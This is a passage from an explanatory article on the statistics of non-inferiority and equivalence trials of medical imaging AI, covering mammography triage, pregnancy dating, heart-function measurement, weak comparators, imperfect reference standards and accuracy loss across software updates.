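AI triage with tomosynthesis appears to save work, but it may also reduce cancer detection. If cancers and disagreements were about as common in this group as in the whole trial, the 95% interval for detection would extend roughly 12% either side of the estimate, too wide to rule out a 5% loss. Nine of the 11 cancers that the AI scored as low-risk were in tomosynthesis examinations, although fewer than half of the women had one. AI triage therefore probably lost some cancers and found a similar number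 of extra ones, which kept the total stable. Tomosynthesis may also leave less for the AI to add, because it shows radiologists lesions that overlapping tissue would hide on an ordinary mammogram.

### How others presented the result

Some accounts misreported the failure on recall. On the website Synapse Social, a one-line summary below Elías-Cabot's abstract describes the whole strategy as "not noninferior to double reading", although it passed on detection. Allegretto made the opposite mistake in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an article for the trade site AuntMinnie, writing that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, "achieving noninferiority".

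Companies mentioned the extra recalls but not the failed test. RT Medical's *AITIC Study Confirms AI Readiness for Routine Breast Screening* notes that the increase "warrants attention" but still calls the technology ready for broad deployment. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) also compares 11 cancers missed with its Transpara software to 54 missed without it. The 11 include only cancers on mammograms that no radiologist read under the AI strategy. OncoDaily reports that this strategy missed 24 of the cancers standard reading found, so the fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI. ScreenPoint does disclose that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous reading.

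Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported the failed test in their abstract and concluded that the workflow is feasible. ScreenPoint quotes a stronger conclusion from the paper, that AI triage "could be a safe and effective screening strategy". That may be right, but it depends on whether detecting the extra cancers is worth the extra recalls, which the non-inferiority tests did not address.

### Whether the extra cancers justify the extra recalls

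The published percentages imply that the AI strategy recalled about 222 more women than standard reading. Of these, 30 had cancer and 192 did not, which is 6.4 false alarms for each additional cancer. Standard reading had 6.6 false alarms for each cancer it found, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

This is better than radiologists could expect from just recalling more women. If they normally find three-quarters of cancers and their suspicion scores follow bell-shaped curves, raising their false alarms by 15% would raise detection by only about 3%. Even the lower end of AITIC's interval is 6.6%. The AI probably made the radiologists better at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue, as well as more willing to recall women.

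On the best estimate, anyone who would accept more than 6.4 false alarms to find one more cancer should prefer the AI strategy. But that estimate is uncertain, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the trial shows a net benefit with 95% confidence only for someone who would accept about 16 or more. Many people would, but the investigators could have agreed on a figure with patients beforehand and tested against it.

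Besides causing worry and an extra appointment, a false alarm can discourage women from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screenings in which 77% of women returned after a correct all-clear, but only 61% after a false alarm that led to short-interval follow-up. If the 192 women in Córdoba reacted as strongly, about 31 more of them would skip their next screen than after a correct all-clear. At the trial's detection rates, this would leave about 0.2 cancers undetected in the next round, a small loss compared with 30 extra detections.

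Overdiagnosis is a more serious objection because it casts doubt on the value of the detections. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy for a lesion that would never have harmed her, yet her diagnosis counts as a success in the detection rate. A false alarm, by contrast, ends when further tests find no cancer. Wang, Liu and colleagues report estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, so nobody can say with confidence how many of the 30 additional cancers were overdiagnosed.

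Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, which implies that about 14 of the 30 extra cancers were in situ, compared with about a fifth of the cancers found by standard reading. If only the 16 invasive cancers count as a benefit, the number of false alarms per extra cancer doubles to 12. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of invasive tumours that were low-grade, small or had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find cancers at this stage, but overdiagnosed cancers would look much the same.

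AITIC cannot show whether the extra cancers found with AI are earlier diagnoses or overdiagnosis, because it is a paired trial. A trial with separate groups could, if it followed them for long enough. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the group screened without it should catch up as its cancers appear between screens or at later rounds. If the excess in the AI group never disappears, the remaining extra cases are probably overdiagnosis.

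## Equivalence trials of AI that produces a measurement

Some AI software produces a measurement, such as the age of a fetus or the ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), instead of a decision to recall or clear a patient. An error in either direction can cause harm. If the estimated age of a fetus is too high, doctors may deliver it too early or withhold drugs that protect premature babies. If the estimate is too low, they may give those drugs needlessly or let the pregnancy run too long. Doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction is around 35% or below, so a reading that is too low can lead to unnecessary surgery, and one that is too high can deny a patient a useful device.

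A two-sided margin suits the average signed difference, which counts readings that are too high as positive and readings that are too low as negative. A one-sided margin is usually better for measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity or the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction), because greater accuracy is rarely a reason to reject an AI system. Published studies sometimes reverse these choices.

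### Two one-sided tests

Let d be the AI's true average reading minus the comparator's, and let δ be the margin. An equivalence trial has two null hypotheses: that the AI reads too low by at least the margin (d ≤ −δ), and that it reads too high by at least the margin (d ≥ δ). The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, tests each hypothesis at the 5% level. The trial shows equivalence only if it rejects both, which requires:

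(observed difference + δ) ÷ standard error > 1.645

(δ − observed difference) ÷ standard error > 1.645

Rearranging the two conditions as for a non-inferiority test shows that both tests succeed exactly when a confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. This is a 90% interval, with 5% left out at each end, because the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96.

Running two tests at 5% keeps the overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%, because the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once. If the AI really reads too high by the full margin, the second test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, regardless of the first test's result. Investigators who want to limit the risk to 2.5% use a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, which can change the conclusion. For example, with a margin of 3 points, an observed difference of 1 and a standard error of 1.1, the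 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.8 and shows equivalence, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 and extends past the margin.

*Hypothesis Testing in Noninferiority and Equivalence MRMC ROC Studies* describes equivalence as two simultaneous non-inferiority tests, in which each method must be non-inferior to the other. Because of the second test, if the two methods are truly equal, an equivalence trial with 80% power needs nearly 40% more patients than a non-inferiority trial with the same margin and a 5% one-sided test.

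### Dating a pregnancy

*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn et al., 2024) tested whether people with no previous training in ultrasound could date a pregnancy with AI. The study enrolled 400 participants in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Sonographers first established each fetus's age by measuring its length early in pregnancy, when dating is most accurate. At later visits, on randomly chosen dates, a novice with one day's training swept a handheld probe across the abdomen without seeing the images, and the AI estimated the age. A sonographer then measured the fetus with a high-quality machine. Neither the novice nor the sonographer knew the established age or the other's result.

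The main outcome was the difference in mean absolute error between 14 and 27 weeks, with a margin of 2 days in either direction. The researchers used a 95% interval.

| Weeks of pregnancy | AI error, days | Sonographer error, days | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 3.19 | 3.03 | 0.16 (−0.14 to 0.45) |
| 28–36 | 6.07 | 7.12 | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) |
| 37–40 | 11.54 | 9.10 | 2.43 (1.19 to 3.68) |

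The result for 14 to 27 weeks is strong because it would have met even a half-day margin. The two-day margin was very lenient. It would have allowed the AI's average error to be almost two-thirds larger than the sonographers'. With the variability seen in the study, a trial of fewer than 40 participants would have had a 95% chance of meeting that margin if the two methods were equally accurate.

At 28 to 36 weeks the AI was significantly more accurate than the sonographers, but under the study's rule the two counted as equivalent. If the AI had been 2.5 days more accurate, it would have failed the equivalence test because the difference would have exceeded the two-day margin. A one-sided margin would have avoided this. At 37 to 40 weeks the interval includes the two-day margin, so Stringer and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. However, the whole interval is above zero, so the AI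 was less accurate, and the only uncertainty is whether it was worse by more than two days. They sensibly advise against using the tool at term.

The University of North Carolina's press release *AI enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024) says that the technology performed well in patients with a high body mass index. In that group, the AI's average error was 0.7 days larger than the sonographers', with an interval from 0.07 to 1.33. This loss of accuracy is statistically significant but probably too small to matter to most patients.

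A more recent study used a one-sided margin of one day. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* (July 2026) reports that Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues tested the AI on ultrasound sweeps by novices in Chicago and Nairobi, with 385 participants between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. The AI was non-inferior, with an average error of 4.2 days against 4.5 days for standard assessment. The margin allows a smaller loss of accuracy than Stringer's and sets no limit on a gain.

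Neither study's main outcome would show whether the AI tends to overestimate or underestimate gestational age. *Real-time gestational-age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied 285 London pregnancies and found a mean absolute error of 2.1 days. Its statistical model also estimated a systematic difference of about 1.3 days between the AI's dating and the sonographers'. Recalibrating the software could remove that part of the error, but a researcher who looked only at the absolute error would miss it.

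### When a cardiologist's correction is the endpoint

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,495 stored heart ultrasound examinations to a first measurement of ejection fraction by AI or by a sonographer. A cardiologist who was not told which of them had made the measurement then reviewed it and could correct it. The main outcome was the share of examinations in which the cardiologist changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 points.

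Cardiologists made a change of this size in 16.8% of examinations with AI and 27.2% with sonographers. The difference was −10.4 percentage points (95% interval −13.2 to −7.7). The whole interval was below the margin of +5, so the AI was non-inferior, and also below zero, so it was superior. The paper justifies the margin as smaller than the usual variation between repeated human readings. But that variation is measured in points of ejection fraction, and the margin is a difference in the percentage of examinations, so the variation cannot justify the margin. This flaw does not affect the conclusion here because the whole interval is below zero.

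A larger problem is that the outcome measures how often a cardiologist objected to a measurement, not how often it was wrong. People who see a first estimate tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. The final readings differed from the first measurement by an average of 2.8 points with AI and 3.8 with sonographers, but from a cardiologist's earlier reading of the same examination by 6.3 points with AI and 7.2 with sonographers. He et al. interpret this gap as a sign of anchoring. A wrong but plausible measurement could pass the review, and the trial would count it as a success.

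Blinding makes it unlikely that cardiologists deferred to a computer. They guessed the source of the first measurement correctly for 32% of examinations and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. The comparison with the earlier reading also favoured the AI by about one point. It is better evidence of accuracy because the earlier cardiologist had seen neither first measurement, but it still compares one human reading of an ultrasound scan with another. A separate measurement of the same hearts, for example by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), would have been a more independent reference. The trial gives good evidence that AI saves work, since the AI replaced about two minutes of a sonographer's time per examination without adding to the cardiologist's.

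### Equal on average, different in each patient

A confidence interval for an average gives little information about individual patients. Researchers describe how much the difference varies from patient to patient with the 95% limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the patients' differences. If these differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

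*Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* (Sun, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and a sonographer with an experienced cardiologist's reference readings of 40 examinations. The table shows the differences in ejection fraction, in percentage points. The sonographer's 90% interval and limits follow from the published mean and standard deviation.

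| | AI minus reference | Sonographer minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.00 | +2.95 |
| Standard deviation of differences | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| 90% interval for the mean | −1.4 to +1.4 | +1.5 to +4.4 |
| 95% limits of agreement | −10.4 to +10.4 | −7.4 to +13.3 |

The AI had no average bias, but its reading for a single patient could easily be 8 or 10 points out. Suppose a patient's reference value is 40%, above the 35% threshold for considering a defibrillator. If the errors are normally distributed, the AI would put that patient below 35% about one time in six, and would put a patient with a reference value of 30% above it equally often. These errors cancel out in the average, but each could lead to the wrong decision about a defibrillator.

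Enlarging the study to 4,000 similar examinations would shrink the 90% interval for the mean to about ±0.14 points, but the limits of agreement would stay near ±10. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes a system tested on more than 14,000 examinations. Its average bias was only −1.8 points, but its limits of agreement were 14.9 points either side.

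Sun and colleagues declared the AI non-inferior because the upper bound for its mean difference, 1.4, was below a margin of 3. This is a one-sided test of a signed difference, so it rules out only readings that are too high. An AI that read every heart 10 points too low would have passed. The AI they tested would also have passed a two-sided test, since its 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero. The sonographer, who read 2.95 points too high on average, would have failed both tests.

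Investigators can instead design a study to estimate the limits of agreement with a chosen precision. Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, plan to test AI dating of pregnancies on 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The 95% confidence interval for a limit of agreement extends about 1.96 × √(3 ÷ n) standard deviations on either side of it, where n is the number of patients. With 290 women, that is 0.2 standard deviations, or about a tenth of the distance from the mean to the limit, the precision the investigators wanted in each country. With Sun's 40 examinations, the interval around the upper limit of 10.4 points runs from about 7.5 to 13.

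The protocol says the dating system can be considered reliable if it proves "at least equivalent" to standard care, but its main text does not say how wide the limits may be. If nobody sets a maximum width before the results arrive, the investigators will have to judge equivalence after seeing them and, as in any trial that chooses its margin late, will be tempted to choose a maximum that the results meet.

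### Agreement and accuracy

Two methods of measurement can be equally accurate without agreeing, just as two screening pathways can find different cancers. In Stringer's study, the AI and the sonographers each misjudged the gestational age of one pregnancy by more than 14 days between weeks 14 and 27, but not the same pregnancy. Close agreement also doesn't show that either method is accurate.

This matters when researchers use human readers as the benchmark. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, another review, describes a validation of 23 heart measurements in 602 examinations. The AI's measurements differed from those of each of three human readers less than the readers' measurements differed from one another, and met the non-inferiority criteria for every measurement type. This suggests that the AI would make measurements more consistent, but software that imitates the average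 reader has a built-in advantage on this test. If the readers' errors are independent and equally variable, the typical gap between two readers is about 1.4 times the gap between one reader and their shared average. An AI that reproduced that average would look better than any of the readers, even if all three read too high and it copied their bias.

Random error in the AI's measurements also limits how closely they can agree with any other measurements. Eisenkolb's team had the same operator use the AI twice on each woman. Their error estimates imply that 95% of such pairs would be within about 4 days of each other, compared with about 2.7 days for pairs measured by two different sonographers.

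### How a similarity margin sets the size of a study

Higher accuracy can be a fault in software meant to imitate people. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a model observer to test whether faster MRI scans lose fine detail. A model observer is software that stands in for human readers when engineers test new imaging methods. In each test, the observer is given two simulated brain images, one containing a line and the other a pair of dots, and has to pick the dots. If it were much better than people at this, engineers would end up approving scans in which a radiologist could not see the detail, so a two-sided margin is appropriate. They set the margin at 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers and calculated the study size as follows.

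1. In a pilot study, human readers were correct 0.9333 of the time and the software 0.88. This gap of 0.0533 used up more than half of the margin and left 0.0467.
2. The researchers planned four comparisons and corrected for them, which raised the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.5. The standard error therefore had to be below 0.0467 ÷ 2.5, or 0.0187.
3. To be safe, they aimed for 0.0155. With four readers who each assessed different images, this took about 630 image pairs, which they rounded up to 640, or 160 per reader for each comparison.

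A slightly tighter margin of 0.08 would have left 0.0267 and required a standard error below 0.0107. The software's score alone, based on 4,000 pairs, had a standard error of 0.0109, so this design would have been impossible without testing the software on more images, however many human readings it included.

In the main study, Yu and colleagues found the software similar to the readers in all four comparisons. In one of them, the software was correct 95% of the time and the readers 89%, a difference of 0.065 (interval 0.034 to 0.095). The software made fewer than half as many errors as the readers, and the difference was statistically significant but within the margin of 0.1. The researchers call this margin "relatively relaxed" but suitable for a proof of concept. Two of the four intervals ended at 0.095. The paper labels them as 95% intervals, and if they do not already include the correction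 for four comparisons, both would extend past the margin once corrected.

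## Weak comparators and imperfect reference standards

The tests described so far assume that human readers perform as well in the trial as they do at work and that the researchers know who has the disease. If either assumption is false, an AI system can pass even though its true loss of accuracy is larger than the margin.

### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a real difference. A superiority trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one. A non-inferiority trial that finds none may have compared two good tests, or it may have been unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Since 1985, US drug regulations have required reports of such trials to address assay sensitivity. The FDA explains that similar results can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

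Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Their extreme example is a trial in which faulty randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of the old and new treatments, so the groups will have similar results however bad the new treatment is. Such a trial would probably fail to show superiority but would probably show non-inferiority.

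A smaller fault has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose human readers find 80% of cancers and an AI pathway finds 70%, but a clerical error sends a quarter of the images in each group to the wrong pathway. The measured sensitivities become 77.5% and 72.5%, so the AI pathway appears to be five percentage points worse instead of ten.

The dangerous mistakes in a non-inferiority trial are those that make the two groups look alike, such as poor measurement or incomplete follow-up. Recruiting more patients makes the wrong estimate more precise but does not correct it. Mistakes that only add random variation widen the confidence interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show.

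### The constancy assumption

In AI diagnostics, the equivalent of the constancy assumption described earlier for drugs is that radiologists read as well in the study as they do in routine practice. If they normally find 80% of cancers but only 72% in the study, an AI system that finds 72% will look equal to them, even though its sensitivity is eight percentage points lower than that of the care it would replace.

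The European Medicines Agency wants investigators to plan in the protocol to compare the comparator's results, the patients and the missing data with those of earlier trials. In its draft guideline, the agency warns that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently from what the investigators assumed. Screening trials can make this comparison easily because services already record their recall and detection rates. But the comparison cannot show why results differ, and the cause may be a different mix of patients rather than worse reading.

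### Readers at a disadvantage

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, object that many studies give doctors only an image, when at work they would also have the patient's history, records and other tests. This puts doctors at a disadvantage, but not software that analyses only the image. The comparator should be current practice, in which doctors use what they know about the patient, although researchers sometimes defend giving both only the image as equal treatment.

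Laboratory conditions can also lower human performance. Readers may use an unfamiliar viewer, they know no patient depends on their answers, and they see far more disease than usual, which can change how readily they call an image suspicious. This may be why, in the review that *ESR Essentials* cites, AI did better against radiologists in reader studies than against their original screening readings.

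The bias can run the other way. Genin and Grote describe the "John Henry effect", in which doctors who know that researchers are comparing them with a machine may try harder than usual. Genin and Grote also cite a randomised trial of AI for diagnosing childhood cataracts. The software was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier retrospective study had reported an advantage for AI.

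Inexperienced readers are a fair comparator if they are the people the AI would replace. A hospital where a trainee reads scans alone at night could reasonably test software against trainees, but the result would not justify replacing specialists. Readers' experience also matters when the AI assists them. In a skin cancer study that Genin and Grote discuss, less experienced clinicians benefited significantly from AI advice and experienced ones only marginally. When confident, experienced clinicians changed their diagnosis to agree with the AI, the new diagnosis tended to be wrong. A trial with mostly junior readers would therefore overestimate the benefit for a department of senior readers.

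### The study with 204 radiologists

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) compared eight commercial AI models with 204 radiologists from 11 countries. The images came from Moscow clinics and included mammograms, ordinary chest X-rays and fluorography, a form of chest X-ray that some countries use for mass screening. The radiologists used a web viewer to rate each case on a five-point scale. They knew the patients' age and sex but not their clinical history.

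Overall, the AUC was 0.87 for the AI and 0.96 for the radiologists. The AI had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 93%, compared with 91% and 90% for the radiologists. Yet the abstract reports that the AI was non-inferior to radiologists in general on chest X-rays, and to the least experienced radiologists on the other two kinds of image. It also recommends using AI for first reading to reduce radiologists' workload.

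The researchers set no margin, despite the word "non-inferiority" in the title. They tested whether the AUCs differed and treated a non-significant result as non-inferiority. This can be badly misleading, as in the fluorography results, where the AI's AUC was 0.83 on 162 images.

| Radiologists' experience | Images | Radiologists' AUC | p-value for difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 14 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
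| 1–5 years | 42 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 5–10 years | 12 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Over 10 years | 27 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The radiologists with five to ten years' experience ranked every abnormal image above every normal one, but their performance did not differ significantly from the AI's, because there were only 12 images. The claim of non-inferiority to the least experienced group is based on 14 images, on which the AI's AUC was 0.13 lower than theirs. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, advises researchers never to treat a non-significant superiority result as a finding of non-inferiority.

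The claim about chest X-rays has the same flaw. The AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.97 (p = 0.104). The observed difference of 0.05 equals the margin in the breast and pancreatic studies described earlier, so the AI would have failed a test against that margin. The AI had a higher AUC than radiologists in their first year (0.92 against 0.87), but across all three kinds of image the first-year group scored 0.93 and the AI 0.87, which contradicts the paper's statement that the AI models outperformed novices.

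The missing history, the limited viewer and the high share of abnormal images (62% of the mammograms) probably lowered the radiologists' scores. But Arzamasov and colleagues used the median rating of several radiologists for each image, which is usually more accurate than one radiologist's rating. The study is fairly good evidence that the 2021 versions of these AI models were worse than groups of radiologists. It doesn't support using them as first readers, because nobody tested what the next reader would catch.

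### AI as first reader of chest X-rays in Japan

*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) set a margin of five percentage points. The study used 320,329 chest X-rays from a Japanese screening service in which two doctors read every image. In about 70% of examinations, one of 13 screening physicians read first and a specialist read second. In the rest, both readers were specialists.

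The researchers started with the 2,882 examinations that double reading had referred for suspected lung cancer. They excluded those read by two specialists, along with some others, which left 1,847. They used the specialist second reader's opinion as the reference standard. The first readers had detected 59.3% of the suspicious lesions, and three AI models from one company detected between 62.5% and 77.3%. All three met the margin.

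The first readers were a reasonable comparator because the AI would replace them, at least in the 70% of examinations they read. They could also look at earlier images, which the AI could not. The reference standard is the greater problem. Nobody used biopsies or follow-up to check how many of the 1,847 were cancers, so a first reader who correctly dismissed a harmless scar would count as having missed a lesion. Lesions that the second reader overlooked did not count at all.

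With this reference standard, the researchers also could not answer their main question. By definition, the second reader had flagged every lesion in the analysis, so a service could replace its first readers with software that flagged nothing and still find all of these lesions. To learn what a first reader contributes, the researchers would have needed to include cancers that the second reader missed.

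The study had no non-inferiority test for false alarms. On X-rays from people who stayed healthy for two years, the AI models made 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the first readers. The first readers' figure is too low, because the researchers chose these X-rays from those that double reading had passed as normal. But even if all 2,882 referrals had been false alarms, the rate would be 9 per 1,000. Yoshida and colleagues describe the AI's rates as "slightly higher" in their conclusion. Across the whole service, these rates would mean roughly 21,000 to 47,000 false marks for the second readers to dismiss.

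### When healthy patients count as diseased

Random errors in the reference standard usually make two tests look more alike. Suppose radiologists have a true sensitivity of 90% and an AI system 84%, and both flag 5% of healthy people. If a fifth of the patients labelled as diseased are actually healthy, the measured sensitivities are:

- Radiologists: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73.0%
- AI: 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 5% = 68.2%

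The label errors shrink the true loss of 6 points to 4.8, so the AI would meet a five-point non-inferiority margin in a large enough trial. This has the same effect as widening the margin to 6.25 points (5 ÷ 0.8).

The apparent loss in sensitivity shrinks further if the AI system raises more false alarms, because false alarms on healthy people mislabelled as diseased count as detections. If the system flagged 15% of healthy people instead of 5%, its measured sensitivity would be 70.2% and the apparent loss only 2.8 points.

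Drug trials have a similar problem. The emergency medicine blog First10EM gives the example of antibiotics for pneumonia diagnosed without an X-ray. Most of these patients have viral infections, which antibiotics do not treat, so even a placebo could appear non-inferior.

Researchers who knew the share of mislabelled patients could tighten the margin to compensate. In the first example above, a margin of 4 points would rule out a true loss of 5. But they seldom know the share, and the errors may not be random. When radiologists supply the labels, they tend to miss the same subtle lesions as the radiologists in the study. An AI system is marked wrong for finding such a lesion, while a human is marked right for missing it. If the AI was trained on labels made by the same experts, it may repeat their mistakes and look better than it is.

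### When only some patients are verified

Doctors do not biopsy people whose scans look normal. If researchers confirm disease status only in patients with a positive reading, the comparison has verification bias. The direction of that bias depends on which positive readings led to further tests: the AI's, the comparator's or both.

In a hypothetical group of 100 cancers, humans and AI find the same 70, only the humans find another 10, only the AI finds another 4, and neither finds the remaining 16.

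| Patients whose disease status researchers check | Human sensitivity | AI sensitivity | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 74% | −6 |
| Those flagged by humans or AI | 95% | 88% | −7 |
| Those flagged by humans | 100% | 88% | −13 |
| Those flagged by AI | 95% | 100% | +5 |

Old screening records without follow-up resemble the third row and bias the comparison against the AI. The last row is the most dangerous for patients. It could arise in a triage service if nobody reads or follows up the images that the AI clears, because the cancers it misses would then never enter the data.

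Short follow-up causes a milder form of the same problem, because cancers that both pathways missed have not yet appeared. Longer follow-up would help, but some people will not return. Warren and colleagues wanted a later normal mammogram to confirm that a woman had been free of cancer, so they replaced women under 68 who had no later screen with similar women who did. This made the labels more reliable but left out women who did not return, who may differ in other ways.

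### Why 39 months of follow-up gives low sensitivity

Warren and colleagues' study, which began with 50,000 women, counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next three-yearly screen. Of these 723 cancers, the screening service had found 352 at the original screen, so its real-life sensitivity by this standard was 48.7%. That figure could not have been higher, because the other 371 cancers are by definition ones the service did not find at the time.

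The long follow-up lets researchers see whether AI could find cancers earlier, which a count of screen-detected cancers cannot show. But cancers that did not exist at the original screen count as misses for both pathways, which shrinks the difference in sensitivity between them. If an AI pathway missed a tenth of the 352 cancers and matched the other pathway on the rest, its overall sensitivity would be only 4.9 points lower. Warren and colleagues reported each group of cancers separately, which makes such a loss visible.

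### How arbitration pulled the pathways together

The study's 22 readers carried out 8,732 arbitrations across the two pathways, one with two human readers and one with a human reader plus AI. The table gives the number of cancers each pathway flagged, calculated from the published percentages.

| Cancers | Human, before arbitration | Human, after | AI, before arbitration | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
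| Found at original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI pathway identified 70 more cancers than the comparator, a difference of 9.7 percentage points in sensitivity. After arbitration, it identified only 9 more, and the final sensitivities were 49.2% for the AI pathway and 48.0% for the comparator.

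The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, 80 of which the service had not found at the original screen. They often had good reason. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the AI had marked only the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer along with irrelevant areas. The arbitrators could also check for changes since earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI pathway. The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

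The result therefore reflects the performance of the whole pathway more than that of the software. A second reader and arbitration together add only about 2.8 points of sensitivity, as calculated earlier, so an AI system that contributed nothing might have passed a study with a five-point margin.

The comparator also differed slightly from routine care. The new arbitrators dismissed 26 cancers that the service had originally recalled, although some disagreement is inevitable when two panels judge borderline cases. For a quarter of the women at one centre, the paperwork gave the earlier readers' opinions but not the location of anything suspicious. The findings did not change when Warren and colleagues excluded these women. Arbitrating both pathways afresh was a sensible precaution, since any laboratory effect should then have affected both.

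The AI pathway's result may change with use. Only one of the 22 readers had worked with AI before, and in a survey afterwards most said they "somewhat trusted" it. With experience, arbitrators might learn when the software is right and keep more of its detections, or they might accept more of its false alarms.

### Adding a pathway that should fail

The best check on assay sensitivity in a drug trial is a third group that receives a placebo. A trial that fails to show that the established drug beats the placebo can show little about the new drug. The European Medicines Agency considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. It suits conditions in which a temporary delay in treatment does no lasting harm.

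A prospective trial cannot ethically withhold a second reader in a service that considers one necessary, so it has to rely on comparisons with routine performance. In a retrospective imaging study, where the readings affect nobody's care, researchers could add a deliberately bad pathway, with no second reader or with the AI's threshold set far too high, and apply the same non-inferiority test. If the bad pathway passes, the study cannot distinguish useful software from useless software. If it fails, as it should, that result applies only to the readers and images in that study. The extra arbitrations would also take specialists' time.

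### Losing accuracy one generation at a time

Even a series of well-run trials can lead to poor care if each new product is compared only with the one before it. Suppose radiologists find 85% of cancers, and three successive AI products find 82%, 79% and 76%. With a five-point margin and enough patients, each product could pass a trial against its predecessor, but the third is nine points worse than the radiologists. Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep" when it happens with drugs, and Schumi and Wittes mention the term "technocreep" for devices.

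Software is especially prone to it because companies can update a product far more often than they can replace a drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a company that proposes a stream of updates. Each update was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from one update to the next. To gain approval, an update had to be non-inferior on both measures, with a five-point margin, and superior on at least one.

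When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, the software gradually became worse on both measures. Both fell by 1.25 points with every two updates, so eight updates would use up the whole five-point margin. Requiring superiority on one measure did not prevent this, because each update did improve one of them.

Comparing every update only with the original version is also weak, because if the software has since improved by ten points, an update could lose all of that gain and still pass. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each update against every version approved so far, with a limit on the overall rate of wrong approvals. In their simulations, this controlled the decline without blocking many good updates. However, when the proposed versions alternately improved and declined, the laxer comparison with the last approved version gave the best average performance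 because it approved improvements more readily.

A company can easily test new software against its old versions by running them all on the same new images. But according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. New X-ray machines or a change in who attends screening would break that condition. Comparing new software with the original human readers will also become harder. Once a service has used AI for several years, it may have few people who still read without it, and its archive of purely human readings will come from older equipment.

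## Which patients, images and software versions are counted

A trial's result also depends on which patients the researchers analyse. In a mammography trial, some women in the AI group never get an AI reading, because a radiologist switches the software off, a server fails or the software rejects the image. Someone still has to read their mammograms, and the researchers have to decide how to count these women.

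### When the AI group does not get the AI

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep everyone in their original group, whatever happened afterwards, which preserves the balance that randomisation created. This analysis is also cautious in a superiority trial, because patients who get the other group's procedure make the groups more alike and a difference harder to show. In a non-inferiority trial, that added similarity makes non-inferiority easier to show.

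Suppose human readers find 80% of cancers and an AI pathway finds 74%, a true loss of 6 points. If radiologists use the AI for only 70% of the patients in the AI group and read the rest in the usual way, the group's sensitivity is 75.8% (0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 80). The measured loss is then only 4.2 points, and in a large enough trial the AI would meet a five-point margin. In effect, the margin has widened to about 7.1 points (5 ÷ 0.7).

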